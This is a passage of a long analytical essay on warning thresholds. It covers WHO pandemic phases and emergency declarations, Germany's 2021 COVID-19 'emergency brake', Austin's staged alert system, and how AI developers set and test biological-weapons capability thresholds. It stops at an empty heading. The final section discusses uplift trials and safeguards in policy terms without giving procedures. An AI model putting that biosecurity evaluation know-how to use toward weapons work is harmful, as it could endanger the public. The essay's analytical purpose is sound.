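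Fineberg's committee took testimony from critics, governments and manufacturers, and read WHO's internal documents. It found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. The committee was not entirely independent of WHO, since Chan had proposed the review and WHO staff supported its work. But the timing of the declaration strongly supports its finding. If WHO had wanted to trigger vaccine contracts, it could have declared phase 6 in May, when the criterion was arguably already met, rather than waiting.

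The committee also thought critics were judging the decision by what they learned later. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill and 41 percent of those died. These figures are alarming, although they cover only people sick enough to enter a hospital. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, a range whose midpoint was about five times the later estimate of deaths. For several months nobody could have applied a severity test with much confidence.

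WHO had nevertheless given people reasons to distrust it. It kept the names of its expert committee's members secret until the pandemic was over. Five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, but the public could not check that judgment at the time. WHO also stopped regular press conferences on the pandemic after moving to phase 6. The WHO review criticized all of this and the unannounced website edit, and recommended that WHO archive its web pages so that readers could trace changes.

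Distrust may have lasted beyond the pandemic. *Low adherence to influenza vaccination campaigns* raises the possibility that the disputes contributed to low flu vaccine uptake in Italy afterward. If they did, both critics and defenders of WHO have reason to regret how it handled the threshold.

### Why WHO replaced the phases

The review called the six phases needlessly complex because there were more phases than distinct responses. It suggested three phases: a baseline, an alert and a pandemic. It also advised WHO to measure severity every flu season, so that officials would have tested methods ready before the next pandemic. But it recommended defining a pandemic by spread alone and using severity to help governments decide how to respond.

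In 2013 WHO adopted four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* says that the phases are not linked to national actions. Under the guidance, each country should plan for several levels of severity, assess its own risk and respond to what it finds. WHO later added a separate method for rating how easily a flu virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how heavily it burdens health services.

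The new arrangement fits a mild pandemic much better. However, the global phases are no longer a tripwire, because the start of a new phase doesn't require any specific action. A government that wants a binding trigger must write its own, as Germany did when it put infection rates into its COVID-19 law.

An organization that leaves an important factor out of its indicator should expect people to raise that factor when the threshold is near. In May 2009, with the outbreak under way, governments were trying to negotiate what role severity should play, and they could already see how each answer would affect them. They could have settled this more easily while writing the plan. Spread could have triggered measures that take months to prepare, with evidence of severity required for disruptive ones such as closing schools. Requiring severity for phase 6 itself would have been a mistake, because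 the data came too late for vaccine orders.

### Emergencies of international concern

WHO's other warning system, the emergency declaration, covers any disease as well as chemical and radiological hazards. It comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty-like agreement that took effect in 2007 and binds nearly every country. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread and may require a coordinated response, but the Regulations set no numerical thresholds for these criteria.

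The International Health Regulations authorize the WHO Director-General to declare an emergency. The Director-General usually consults an emergency committee of outside experts first, but does not have to follow its advice. After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which countries may ignore without legal penalty.

A declaration brings attention and money to an outbreak, but it can also hurt the country that reported it. In 2009 several governments banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork did not spread swine flu. Fear of such reactions can make an emergency committee reluctant to recommend a declaration. During the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee met three times without recommending one. When it finally did, in July 2019, more than 1,600 people had died.

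Two later outbreaks also divided the experts, and the same Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded in opposite ways.

| Date | Disease | Cases reported | Committee's advice | Emergency declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2020 | COVID-19 | 581, of which 10 were outside China | Divided, with the advice to wait | No |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | 7,818, of which 82 were outside China | Declare | Yes |
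| June 2022 | Mpox | 3,040 in 47 countries | Do not declare, with a few members differing | No |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | More than 16,000 in 75 countries | Six members for, nine against | Yes |

The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and its chair described the members as almost evenly split. Some thought it too early to declare an emergency because few cases had appeared abroad. But the committee had seen a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, which meant the outbreak would keep growing unless something stopped it. A week later the virus was spreading from person to person in several other countries, and the committee recommended a declaration.

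The new evidence supported what the earlier estimate had predicted. Waiting for it amounted to requiring proof of international spread before acting on a strong risk of it. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO had set up to review the pandemic, concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January.

It is less clear how much the lost week mattered. Tedros later argued that the declaration had still given the world enough time, because there were only 82 cases and no deaths outside China (FXStreet's *WHO's Tedros* (2020)). The panel agreed that many governments wasted the time they had, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word with no force under the Regulations. The January declaration had been the highest alarm available in international law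 at the time (WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026)), but "pandemic" sounded more serious to much of the public.

By contrast, Tedros declared mpox an emergency in July 2022 even though most of the committee opposed it. He said that the committee had not reached a consensus. Opponents noted that the disease had killed few people in the outbreak and was largely confined to men who had sex with men, and some members worried about stigma. Those in favor pointed to its rapid spread and to the chance of stopping it before it became established in more places.

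The Regulations permitted both decisions because they don't specify whether a divided committee is a reason to wait or to act. Giving one person the final decision prevents deadlock and lets the public know whom to hold responsible, but it also makes the effective threshold depend on who holds the office and what happened in the last emergency. After COVID-19, for example, Tedros had good reason to fear being late again.

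### The cost of having only one step

The January 2020 committee complained about the "binary nature" of the decision and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Under the cost-loss rule, that would help because a milder alert can be justified at a lower probability. Suppose declaring an emergency costs 30, in lost trade and emergency spending, and would avoid a loss of 100 if the outbreak proves serious. WHO should then declare an emergency when the chance of a serious outbreak passes 30 percent. A milder alert that costs 5 and would avoid a loss of 40 is worth raising once that chance passes 12.5 percent.

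Adding an intermediate step brings the first response forward but delays the strongest one. Once the milder alarm is in place, the full alarm avoids a further loss of only 60 for an extra cost of 25, so it becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 42 percent instead of 30. For most outbreaks this is a good trade-off, because early measures such as contact tracing are inexpensive and work best when there are few cases.

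Some public-health experts think preventing outbreaks matters more than declaring emergencies earlier. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a study of mpox by Els Torreele for the Independent Panel. Mpox had circulated in Africa for more than fifty years before WHO declared it an international emergency in 2022. Wealthy countries then received vaccines, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the center of the epidemic, did not. By 2023 cases there were rising and a new variant had appeared, but Torreele says "nobody was really listening until August 2024," when WHO declared a second emergency. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, wants steady spending on local health care so that fewer outbreaks become emergencies. Clark and Torreele are right that a declaration is a poor substitute for prevention, but some outbreaks will spread despite good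 local care, and WHO will still need a way to raise the alarm.

### The "pandemic emergency"

WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had. The amendments added a tier called a "pandemic emergency," which sits above the existing one. It applies to an infectious disease that already counts as an international emergency and that meets four further conditions, the first three of which a high risk can satisfy:

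- it spreads widely to and within several countries;
- it overwhelms their health systems;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

These conditions include much of what the 2009 phases left out. A virus that spreads everywhere but makes few people seriously ill would probably not qualify. Because "high risk" is enough, WHO can also act before the damage is visible. But the conditions are much harder to check than a count of regions, and experts can disagree about every one of them.

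On 17 May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease and had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and two confirmed cases in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. WHO did not know how many people had the disease, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason for concern because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of unexplained deaths suggested a much larger outbreak.

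Tedros declared the emergency two days before the committee met, which the Regulations allow when the affected countries agree that there is an emergency. The committee supported the declaration (WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). He and the committee also concluded that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. That decision was not close, because WHO rated the risk as very high in the Democratic Republic of the Congo but low in countries that did not border the affected area. Tedros reached the same conclusion in August, after a second meeting (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)), and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations again in late November.

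The first declaration came much earlier in the outbreak than it did in the 2018 Ebola epidemic. The new tier may have helped, since an international emergency is no longer WHO's highest level of alert and may therefore seem less drastic. But one outbreak isn't enough evidence to show this, and the cases in Kampala and the criticism of earlier delays were also good reasons to move quickly.

No borderline case has yet tested the pandemic emergency tier. When one does, a lot of money may depend on the decision. Under the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. Governments that want those supplies for their own citizens would have a reason to argue that the threshold has not been reached.

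## Germany's COVID-19 emergency brake: from political agreement to law

WHO's declarations do not oblige any government to impose restrictions, so countries wrote their own thresholds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany's was unusually clear. In March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the sixteen states agreed on an "emergency brake" (*Notbremse*). A state would reverse its latest reopening wherever reported infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people per week for three days. Anyone could look up the number each morning. When it passed 100, some states applied the brake, while others softened or replaced it. Seven weeks after the agreement, parliament replaced it with a law under which restrictions took effect automatically.

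### What the incidence figure measured

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public-health agency, published the seven-day incidence daily. This is the number of infections reported in a district over seven days per 100,000 residents. A district of 50,000 people passes 100 with its 51st reported case in a week.

The seven-day incidence lags behind the epidemic. Mohring, Burger and colleagues (2021), in *Starker Effekt von Schnelltests*, fitted an epidemic model to that spring's data and estimated that an infection took 7.6 days on average to appear in the statistics. Under the later law, restrictions began on the fifth day above the threshold at the earliest. By then the infections behind the first high reading were about two weeks old. Waiting for three high readings in a row also gives less protection against a chance spike than it seems to, because the first and third readings share five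 of their seven days. Cases from an outbreak at one factory, for example, stay in the figure for a week and can raise all three readings.

Holidays also distort the figure. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) describes "huge reporting gaps" around Easter, when states were deciding whether to apply the brake.

The volume of testing matters most. Mohring's group estimated that the share of infections detected by tests varied between 23 and 71 percent from late January to mid-May. A reported incidence of 100 means about 435 real infections per 100,000 people at the lower rate and about 141 at the higher one. The level of infection that triggered the brake could therefore fall by two-thirds while the written threshold stayed at 100. These estimates assume that cases rise and fall each week because people have fewer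 contacts at weekends, whereas most researchers attribute the pattern to slow reporting. But more testing does raise reported incidence. Berger, Gauß and colleagues (2021), in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16*, found that reported workplace infections in Bavaria jumped when employers had to start offering tests in April, and then fell.

Testing pupils finds infected children, and isolating them slows the virus, but the reported incidence rises first. That rise can close the schools, which ends the testing. Mohring and colleagues call this the test-incidence dilemma. They still think governments should tie restrictions to a published figure, so that people can understand the restrictions and plan ahead.

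Berger and colleagues prefer the reproduction number R, the average number of people each patient infects. R depends on how fast cases are growing, so the share of infections that tests catch doesn't affect it as long as that share stays constant. But R doesn't measure how many people are ill. When R is 0.9, new infections are falling, but hospitals can still be full.

### From 35 to 100 in three weeks

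In February 2021 the chancellor and premiers had agreed that states could reopen shops and museums once the incidence was stable at 35 or below. On 3 March they set new thresholds (Bundesregierung, *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin*, 2021). Shops and museums could open normally at an incidence below 50, and by appointment between 50 and 100. If the incidence was above 100 for three consecutive days, the rules in force until 7 March would return.

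The politicians had respectable reasons to loosen the February threshold, since vaccines would soon protect the oldest people and rapid tests had become plentiful. But in the same document they warned that new variants were pushing infections up again. The national incidence was about 65, which was above the February threshold and would have kept most of these places closed.

Four of the sixteen states added statements to the agreement on the day it was made. Saxony considered some of the openings indefensible without compulsory testing. Thuringia wanted the incidence supplemented by other indicators, such as vaccination among vulnerable people and the occupancy of intensive care units. Lower Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt left themselves room to depart from the brake by saying they understood the steps as an *Orientierungsrahmen*, a framework for guidance, which they would apply in light of court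 rulings, proportionality and the supply of tests.

The other fourteen had not promised anything enforceable either. The meeting of chancellor and premiers cannot make law, so each state had to put the agreement into its own regulations. The agreement also applied the brake when the incidence passed 100 "in a state or a region," but it did not define a region or include a rule for a district above 100 in a state below 100.

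### What the states did above 100

Bavaria wrote the brake into its rules and applied it district by district (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2021). In a statement published by the Handwerkskammer Reutlingen, a chamber of skilled trades, Baden-Württemberg's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, promised that the earlier rules would return above an incidence of 100. He said the country must not repeat the autumn's mistake of letting the second wave rage for too long. Hamburg went further and imposed a night curfew about three weeks before the federal law.

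Brandenburg chose to reverse its openings by district instead of across the state. On 18 March, one district had an incidence above 200 and five more were above 100, and the state government (Landesregierung Brandenburg) argued that local closures suited such uneven conditions better. This was a fair reading of "a state or a region." Over Easter, however, the government let up to five people from two households meet regardless of incidence, and acknowledged that this loosened the brake somewhat.

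North Rhine-Westphalia allowed districts with an incidence above 100 to keep shops and museums open to people with a negative test. Berlin also kept its shops open and required tests. The argument was that a customer who had just tested negative posed little risk. That may have been right, but the agreement had called for a return to the old rules, with no exception for people who tested negative.

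The chancellor and premiers met again on 22 March. Their new text, the Bundesregierung's *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin* (2021), says states must apply the brake consistently. It lists tougher measures for districts above 100, including curfews, but lets states choose among them. It also lets states reopen parts of public life in selected regions as "model projects" with testing. The leaders also agreed on an Easter shutdown, which Merkel withdrew two days later.

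Klöckner and Waschinski reported in *Längerer Lockdown steht bevor*, in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, that as the incidence rose, so did doubts about whether it was the right indicator. The main objection was that an incidence of 100 would cause fewer deaths once the oldest people were vaccinated. In its text of 22 March, the Bundesregierung answered that the new variant was deadlier and younger patients stayed in intensive care longer, so with exponential growth the hospitals would reach their limit only a little later than before.

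Both sides had reasonable arguments. Berger and colleagues found that in Bavaria, infections among people in their forties and people over 80 best predicted intensive-care occupancy in the second wave, while infections among those aged 50 to 65 did so in the third. An incidence of 100 no longer indicated the same demand for intensive care as it had in December, which was a good reason to recalculate the threshold. Thuringia had at least raised the problem on 3 March, before the brake was due.

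Even full compliance with the brake might not have been enough. On 19 March, MODUS-COVID (2021), a modeling team at the Technical University of Berlin, warned that the brake would not keep the third wave smaller than the second. On 28 March, Merkel complained on television that several states were not applying the brake and raised the possibility of a federal law.

### The federal law

Parliament passed the law on 21 and 22 April, with the national incidence at about 160. A draft from the federal health ministry explains the choice of 100 as the threshold. States were already supposed to take special measures at 50, so an incidence of 100 meant that those measures had failed to prevent a doubling. This reasoning supports acting at 100, but it would have supported 90 or 120 equally well.

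| | Agreement of 3 March | Federal law of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 100 for three days in a state or region | Above 100 for three days in a district or city |
| Who brings the restrictions into force | Each state, through its own regulations | Nobody, because they apply automatically two days later |
| Response | Return to the rules in force until 7 March | Listed restrictions, including a night curfew |
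| Release | No separate rule for lifting the brake | Below 100 for five working days in a row |
| End | State regulations ran to 28 March and needed renewal | 30 June 2021 |

When incidence was above 100, people had to stay at home between 10 pm and 5 am, with exceptions for work, emergencies and, until midnight, solitary exercise. A household could meet only one other person, not counting that person's young children. Schools had to alternate between classroom and distance teaching, and if incidence stayed above 165 for three days, they had to stop most classroom teaching. The government's draft had set that threshold at 200. States could be stricter than the law but not more lenient.

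The longer waiting period for release keeps a district with an incidence near 100 from switching its restrictions on and off every few days. It also means that a district needs more evidence to reopen than to close.

Some state politicians resented the change. During the debate in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, one speaker regretted that parliament had missed the chance to use the states' experience (*1003. Sitzung*, 2021). A uniform rule does lose local knowledge, but in March local discretion had also allowed states to postpone unpopular closures.

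The release worked as automatically as the trigger. The Sozialministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Lagebericht COVID-19* (2021) shows 7 of the state's 44 districts above 100 on 20 May and none above 165. A week later the ministry counted one above 100. The law expired on 30 June, as planned.

### The Constitutional Court's decision

On 19 November 2021 Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, rejected complaints against the curfew and the limits on meetings. Its decision, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), deals at length with the fact that the restrictions applied automatically. The complainants argued that a restriction with no official decision behind it leaves people with nothing to challenge and ignores individual circumstances. The judges replied that people could still ask an ordinary court whether a restriction applied to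 them, and that the realistic alternative, a state regulation, would have been just as general. They also accepted parliament's reason for acting, which was that states had applied the earlier agreements inconsistently and left gaps in protection.

The judges treated the choice of 100 as the incidence threshold as a matter for parliament. Incidence gave the earliest warning of rising infections, the public could easily follow it, and the evidence available in April supported its use. The danger was clear from that month's figures, with 5,049 COVID-19 patients in intensive care and only 6.9 percent of the population fully vaccinated.

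The most useful part of the decision for tripwires in general concerns the burden of proof. The Federal Constitutional Court held that a government may not simply resolve uncertainty against the people whose rights it restricts. But when lives are at stake and the science is unsettled, parliament needs only a defensible assessment of the evidence it has, and the measure does not become unlawful if the forecast later proves wrong. The longer a restriction lasts, the less parliament may rely on an early guess that it could have checked. The brake lasted barely ten weeks, which helped it survive the court's review.

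The court upheld the school closures in a separate decision on the same day. According to its press release, reprinted by LabourNet (2021), the judges recognized for the first time that children have a right to schooling that they can assert against the state.

### Did the law end the third wave?

Infections fell quickly after the law took effect, but their growth had begun to slow earlier. Berger and colleagues date the fall in R to mid-April. COVID-Simulator (2021), a model at Saarland University, put R at 0.975 on 21 April, just below 1, the level under which an epidemic shrinks. Its report a week later found no effect of the law yet. By 2 June, COVID-Simulator estimated R at 0.59 and credited both the brake and vaccination.

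Schuppert and colleagues make the strongest case for the law. They compared infection growth rates before Easter, between Easter and 24 April, and in the three weeks after that. Infections slowed in the second period and fell steeply in the third, including among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated. During the second period, cases grew more slowly in states with strict contact limits than in those with looser ones. That difference disappeared once the law imposed the same limits everywhere. In Hamburg, which already had a curfew, the law had no detectable effect.

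This pattern fits the idea that contact limits worked. It cannot show how much the law added, because the law came into force everywhere at once and left no comparison group. Several states had also tightened their rules while parliament was debating. The Landesregierung Brandenburg's *Coronavirus* (2021), for example, announced a curfew above an incidence of 100 from 19 April. Some of the effect attributed to the law may therefore have begun before it came into force. Comparing districts just above 100 with districts just below would be a better test, although people and tests move across district lines.

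Mohring and colleagues used their model to try to separate the causes. They set vaccination, contacts and detection, one at a time, to the level expected without the measures and calculated how many more infections would have followed. All three had effects of similar size, with testing having the largest. But the contact rate in their model also reflects the weather, the spread of new variants and people's own caution, so it does not isolate the law's effect either. Mobility data provide more direct but narrower evidence. MODUS-COVID found that the curfews reduced night-time activity in North Rhine-Westphalia and parts of the southwest.

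The law probably sped up a decline that had already started. Nobody has shown by how much.

### The move to hospital admissions

In September 2021, with many more people vaccinated, parliament made hospital admissions the main indicator for restrictions and left the thresholds to the states. In November the chancellor and premiers again relied on a political agreement, setting common steps at 3, 6 and 9 weekly admissions per 100,000 people.

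Hospital admission counts depend less on testing than infection counts do, but they also have measurement problems. CODAG, the Munich statistics group behind Berger's report, compared two official sources for Germany and found that the Robert Koch Institute's figures were 1.2 to 1.6 times those of the European disease-control agency. A rate of 2.5 in the European data could be 3 to 4 in the German data. The gap seemed widest near the peaks of the waves, when a threshold matters most.

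### How Austin calculated its thresholds

Since May 2020, Austin, Texas, had used hospital admissions to set its COVID-19 alert stage. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers and city officials derived the thresholds for the four stages (blue, yellow, orange and red). They chose admissions because case counts depend on the availability of tests and deaths come weeks too late to act on.

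Let c be the social and economic cost of a day in a given stage. The researchers looked for the thresholds that

minimize the expected sum of c over all days,

subject to P(COVID-19 patients never exceed the intensive-care beds) ≥ 0.95.

They set c at 1 for a blue day, 10 for yellow, 100 for orange and 1,000 for red. They simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times for each candidate set of thresholds, then tested the best set on 300 new simulations. With 331 beds available, the best set had the city enter yellow, orange and red when the seven-day average of daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120. The city would stay in each stage for at least two weeks.

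| Policy | Indicator | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, four stages | Admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimized, two stages | Admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimized for all hospital beds | Admissions | 0 | 20% |
| France's thresholds | Share of intensive-care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard's thresholds | New cases | 42 | 0% |

France's thresholds do badly on both measures because by the time intensive-care beds fill, many future patients are already infected. Harvard's red threshold, 25 new cases per 100,000 people per day, equals a German weekly incidence of 175. It is safe in the simulation but keeps the city in red three times as long as the optimized policy.

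The comparison favors the optimized policy, since the researchers designed and tested it on the same model. Treating a red day as ten times as bad as an orange one is also a judgment. Nobody measured that ratio, and a different one could give different thresholds. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, a study of an earlier two-stage version, found its policies fairly robust to uncertainty about transmission but not to weaker protection for vulnerable people. Still, anyone who disagrees with Austin's thresholds can see which assumption to dispute, which was not possible with Germany's threshold of 100.

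The city followed the method closely but did not always announce changes immediately. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and found that orange and red should start earlier. According to Yang and colleagues, the city delayed announcing the new thresholds to avoid undermining public trust, until admissions were rising but still some way below them.

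The change was sound, but keeping it quiet was risky. For a time, residents who checked the published thresholds saw numbers the city no longer intended to use. If they had found out, they would have had little reason to believe that the next unannounced change would also make the policy more cautious.

Austin moved to red on 23 December, in line with the revised thresholds, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. In the model, red meant a stay-at-home order, but the actual response was weaker. Texas limited what its cities could require, and the state's Supreme Court blocked Austin's order to stop restaurants from serving diners late at night over New Year.

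By March 2021 the county around Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues, who include the city's mayor, attribute part of the difference to the alert system. They may be right, but the comparison does not adjust for Austin's population being younger and richer than that of the worst-hit counties.

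## Biological-weapons thresholds at AI companies, 2025–2026

Germany's emergency brake depended on a number that anyone could look up. AI developers have instead described their biological-weapons thresholds in words, and each company decides for itself whether a model fits the description. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new model was, or might be, at or near such a threshold, though none of them could show that a model had crossed it.

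The three companies' frameworks have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) pairs capability thresholds (levels of ability at which the company has said it needs stronger safeguards) with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 adds defenses against persistent misuse and against model theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, each with a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the level before the next round of tests.

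The table gives the thresholds as they stood in mid-2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "Substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced states |
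| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector," or complete the whole process without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties |

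"Significantly," "substantially" and "meaningful" do not specify an amount of help. Help must also be measured against a baseline. OpenAI's framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If testers instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single improvement seeming significant.

These definitions are also vague about the people they describe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A "basic technical background" could describe either group. Every test also uses a substitute task, because letting volunteers build a weapon would be unsafe.

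### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic tried to quantify "significantly" with a planning trial, summarized in its first Risk Report (February 2026). Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The threshold for ASL-3 was a score 2.8 times that of the internet-only group.

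| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent. If the ± figures are margins of error, the true score for Opus 4 could be between 50 and 76 percent, a range that includes the 70 percent threshold. The range for Sonnet 4, 31 to 53 percent, is well below it. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

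Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." On 22 May 2025, it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025)), while Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Opus 4 would also have stayed at ASL-2 if the policy had required proof of danger. The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological content.

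OpenAI made a similar choice in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. That month Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1, but not necessarily the critical level itself.

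Placing the burden of proof on showing safety lowered Anthropic's effective threshold. With a margin of error of 13 points, any average above 57 percent in its planning trial would have left the company unable to rule out a true average of 70 percent. The effective threshold was therefore about 2.3 times the internet group's score instead of 2.8 times.

A rule that a company must act as though a model has passed a threshold unless it can show otherwise is easiest to follow when safeguards are affordable. Anthropic (2026) says in the announcement of its policy's third version that it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Higher levels could be different. The announcement cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible." A company bound by the rule would then have to provide safeguards that it can't. The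 third version drops the rule and also withdraws Anthropic's commitment to pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company instead publishes its reasoning about whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that this had mostly failed, because its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity." They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high.

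Human experts score 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, scored 48.3 percent. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered safe enough for ASL-2, also beat the experts, with 39.7 percent. Comparing a model's score with the experts' therefore cannot show whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

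Test scores are also hard to translate into estimates of danger. Anthropic gives three reasons in the Risk Report: it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, its tests use substitute tasks, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing, such as how to recognize that a cell culture looks unhealthy. If it matters a lot, a model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner.

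After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic stopped trying to determine where each new model stood relative to the threshold. It applied ASL-3 to any model with similar or greater general capabilities, and reserved the costly planning trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. The Risk Report therefore lists Opus 4's result in place of one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to decide on safeguards, since stronger models would get them anyway. But it produced little new evidence about how dangerous the company's best models were, and outsiders would need that evidence to be convinced.

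### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test in a laboratory whether AI helps beginners. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy.

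The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best available models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI. After that they received only a goal for each task, and had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked in 39 four-hour sessions. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

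| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first comparison was the researchers' preregistered main outcome, and it showed no benefit. The last was statistically significant, but it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, and it was one of many comparisons. Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the fact, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

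AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was too small to show whether AI helps beginners. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate. Reliably detecting a doubling would have taken more than 500 participants. The results are compatible with AI being useless to beginners and with AI doubling their chances of finishing, but they make a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

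Those models were out of date when the results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Six days later, the company said in its policy announcement that laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A reassuring result about the models tested in summer 2025 cannot justify removing safeguards from their successors.

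Results are clearer for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. People often quote the increase in accuracy as 4.16-fold, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. AI seems to have eased the bottleneck of finding information sooner than that of carrying out a procedure.

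### From "cannot rule out" to "crossed"

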